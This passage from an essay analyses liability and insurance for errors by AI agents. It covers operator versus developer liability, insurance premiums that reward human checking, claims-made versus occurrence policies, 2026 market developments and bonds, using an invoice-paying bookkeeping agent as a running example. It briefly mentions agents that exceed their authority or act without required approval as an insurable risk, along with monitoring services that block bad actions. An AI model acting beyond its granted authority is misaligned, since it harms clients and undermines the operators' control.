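Operator liability gives the developer no reason to improve the AI. Customers can't see how much the developer invests in improvements, so they won't pay more for them, and the developer gains from investing only if it might otherwise have to pay damages. De Chiara and colleagues therefore find that operator liability can produce a better overall result than developer liability only if it leads the operator to check the AI. In the illustration, a liable operator checks if the AI's reliability is between about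 14% and 89%. Above that range, the operator trusts the AI without checking, so making the developer liable is better. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

A compromise would make the developer liable only if the operator had checked. This encourages operators to check, but they may check too much, just to shift liability to the developer. Courts would also need proof that the operator checked, and an approval record alone doesn't provide it.

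The model includes no delay and assumes that both parties can pay. One way to add delay is to suppose that the operator expects to pay only part of the loss. At 70% reliability, the operator stops checking if it expects to pay less than about 64% of the loss. A one-year deadline for claims would cause this if errors took 18 months on average to surface. The developer, which owes nothing under this rule, still wouldn't invest. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), whose work suggests making the manufacturer liable for whatever its customers can't pay as one remedy.

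### How a premium could reward checking

Insurance could make deployers pay for late failures sooner, through their premiums. If the bookkeeping company checks nothing, an insurer that covers all its errors should expect to pay about $200,000 for each month's work. Checking the high-risk invoices costs $30,000 and lowers the expected payout by $96,000, which the insurer could pass on as a lower monthly premium. The saving would appear in this year's budget, so even a manager who planned to leave before the errors surfaced would want it.

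This works only if the insurer can see how well the company checks. Otherwise the premium doesn't depend on checking, and an insured company has less reason to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. One remedy is to leave the company with part of each loss. It would have to bear at least 31% to have a reason to keep checking, because 31% of $9.60 is about $3. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other tools, including premiums based on individual risk, monitoring, conditions on cover, and refusal to pay if the customer broke those conditions.

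Insurers often rely on annual questionnaires, which customers may answer wrongly by mistake or on purpose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers instead use independent audits and repeated technical tests, and also ask how often people override the agent. An insurer could measure more directly how well the clerks check by planting errors.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors because they pay if they misjudge a risk. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.) Their evidence comes from other industries. For example, insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. The laboratory introduced a standard for a new kind of circuit breaker in 1996, and electrical fires in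 American homes fell from over 63,000 that year to about 46,000 in 2019. Other changes may have contributed to the decline. Insurers could also learn from each fire because fires surface immediately, whereas they learned about the harm from asbestos too late.

### Pricing losses that nobody has seen

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but those claims can be as incomplete as a deployer's own records. If an insurer's business doubled every six months and errors took 18 months on average to surface, a premium based on past claims alone would be about a third of what it should be. Insurers normally use the pattern of earlier claims to add an allowance for losses that have occurred but haven't been reported. That allowance is harder to estimate for agents, because they have no long record of claims and each update may change how they fail.

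Trout and colleagues expect models based on past losses to lag behind agents for this reason, and propose using test results instead. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes estimating losses from records of an agent's behaviour and details of where it works and what customers could lose. Tests give results at once, but the insurer still has to estimate what each error will cost and allow for kinds of error nobody thought to test for.

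The same failure may also affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, at least for now. But if the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the cause could be the model or the company's own supplier list. Eighteen months later, the company and its insurer may be unable to settle which it was without a log.

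### Which year's policy pays?

Suppose an AI agent pays the wrong supplier in March 2027 and the client files a claim in September 2028. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during its term, no matter when the claim is filed, so the 2027 policy pays. A claims-made policy covers claims filed during its term, so the 2028 policy pays, if the company still has one and it doesn't exclude AI.

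Occurrence policies protect customers better against slow failures, but insurers may face claims for decades, as they did with asbestos. Claims-made policies let an insurer change its price or withdraw each year. If the bookkeeping company closed with a claims-made policy, its clients would have no cover for the errors still hidden in their books unless the company had bought an extension for late claims. A one-year extension would cover about 49% of those errors, and a three-year extension about 86%.

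The two kinds of policy also reward oversight differently. An occurrence insurer must charge in the first year for all the errors it expects from that year's work. A claims-made insurer must cover only the 27% or so that surface by the end of the year, so it can charge much less at first, which leaves less room for a discount for careful checking. Under a claims-made policy, a company that expected to close or change insurers soon might pay for few of its errors.

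### The market in 2026

Most policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wordings, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* notes that the main form works with both occurrence and claims-made versions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

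These exclusions may change little for an invoice agent, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not a payment to the wrong supplier. A bookkeeping company would claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers clients' losses from professional mistakes. Lucas reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) that exclusions are spreading to those policies too. Even without an exclusion, cover generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), so a client may have to show what the company itself did wrong.

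Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy coverage from other insurers. Verisk is nevertheless considering further exclusions for AI agents.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy may cover misdirected transactions, the cost of correcting output, and agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. These risks are similar to the invoice agent's failures, but the policy's value for slow failures would depend on when a customer has to report them.

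Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, which Hindustan Times calls "a de facto audit". Some standards for agents also require quarterly technical tests. The start-up Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). A monitoring company that pays for the failures it misses has a stronger reason to catch them than one that only sells software.

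Demand is harder to judge. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI. But *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, says most companies haven't bought such policies. Insurers do not appear to have published data on premiums or paid claims for agent cover, so nobody outside the industry can tell whether careful deployers pay less or whether insured deployers make fewer errors.

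### Bonds and mandatory cover

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. A law could require deployers to insure, or to post a bond, which is money set aside for anyone they harm. A bond remains available after a deployer closes, as long as nobody releases it too early.

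The bookkeeping company would need a bond of about $1.9 million to cover its hidden errors, even with the high-risk checks in place. If a large company can raise money at 5% a year and a small one at 15%, the bond costs the large company about 8 cents per invoice and the small one about 23 cents.

Shavell objects that such rules can shut out firms that ought to operate. An accident at a chemical plant might cause $2 million of damage, but accidents are rare enough that the average damage is only $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a requirement to hold $2 million would exclude it if it had less.

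Mandatory insurance avoids this problem because a firm pays a premium based on the average loss instead of covering the worst one itself. But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring insurance leads firms to take more care only if insurers can observe how careful they are. If insurers can't, the requirement weakens firms' incentive to take care, and in Shavell's earlier model, fully insured firms take none. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a law requiring deployers to insure should also require records that insurers can check.

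Rather than a broad mandate, Trout favours a narrow one that would make the largest AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they might own jointly. He sees less scope for insurance to reduce small, routine losses, because competition and ordinary liability already give firms some reason to prevent them. Wrong payments are small and routine, but competition and liability give firms less reason to prevent losses that surface late.

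Insurers' requirements can also favour large firms. A $20,000 annual audit costs 1.7 cents per invoice for a company that handles 100,000 invoices a month, but $1.67 per invoice for one that handles 1,000. An insurer could ask the smaller company for a cheaper test. Planting 100 errors a year at $20 each would cost about 17 cents per invoice and measure the share its clerks catch to within about 8 percentage points.
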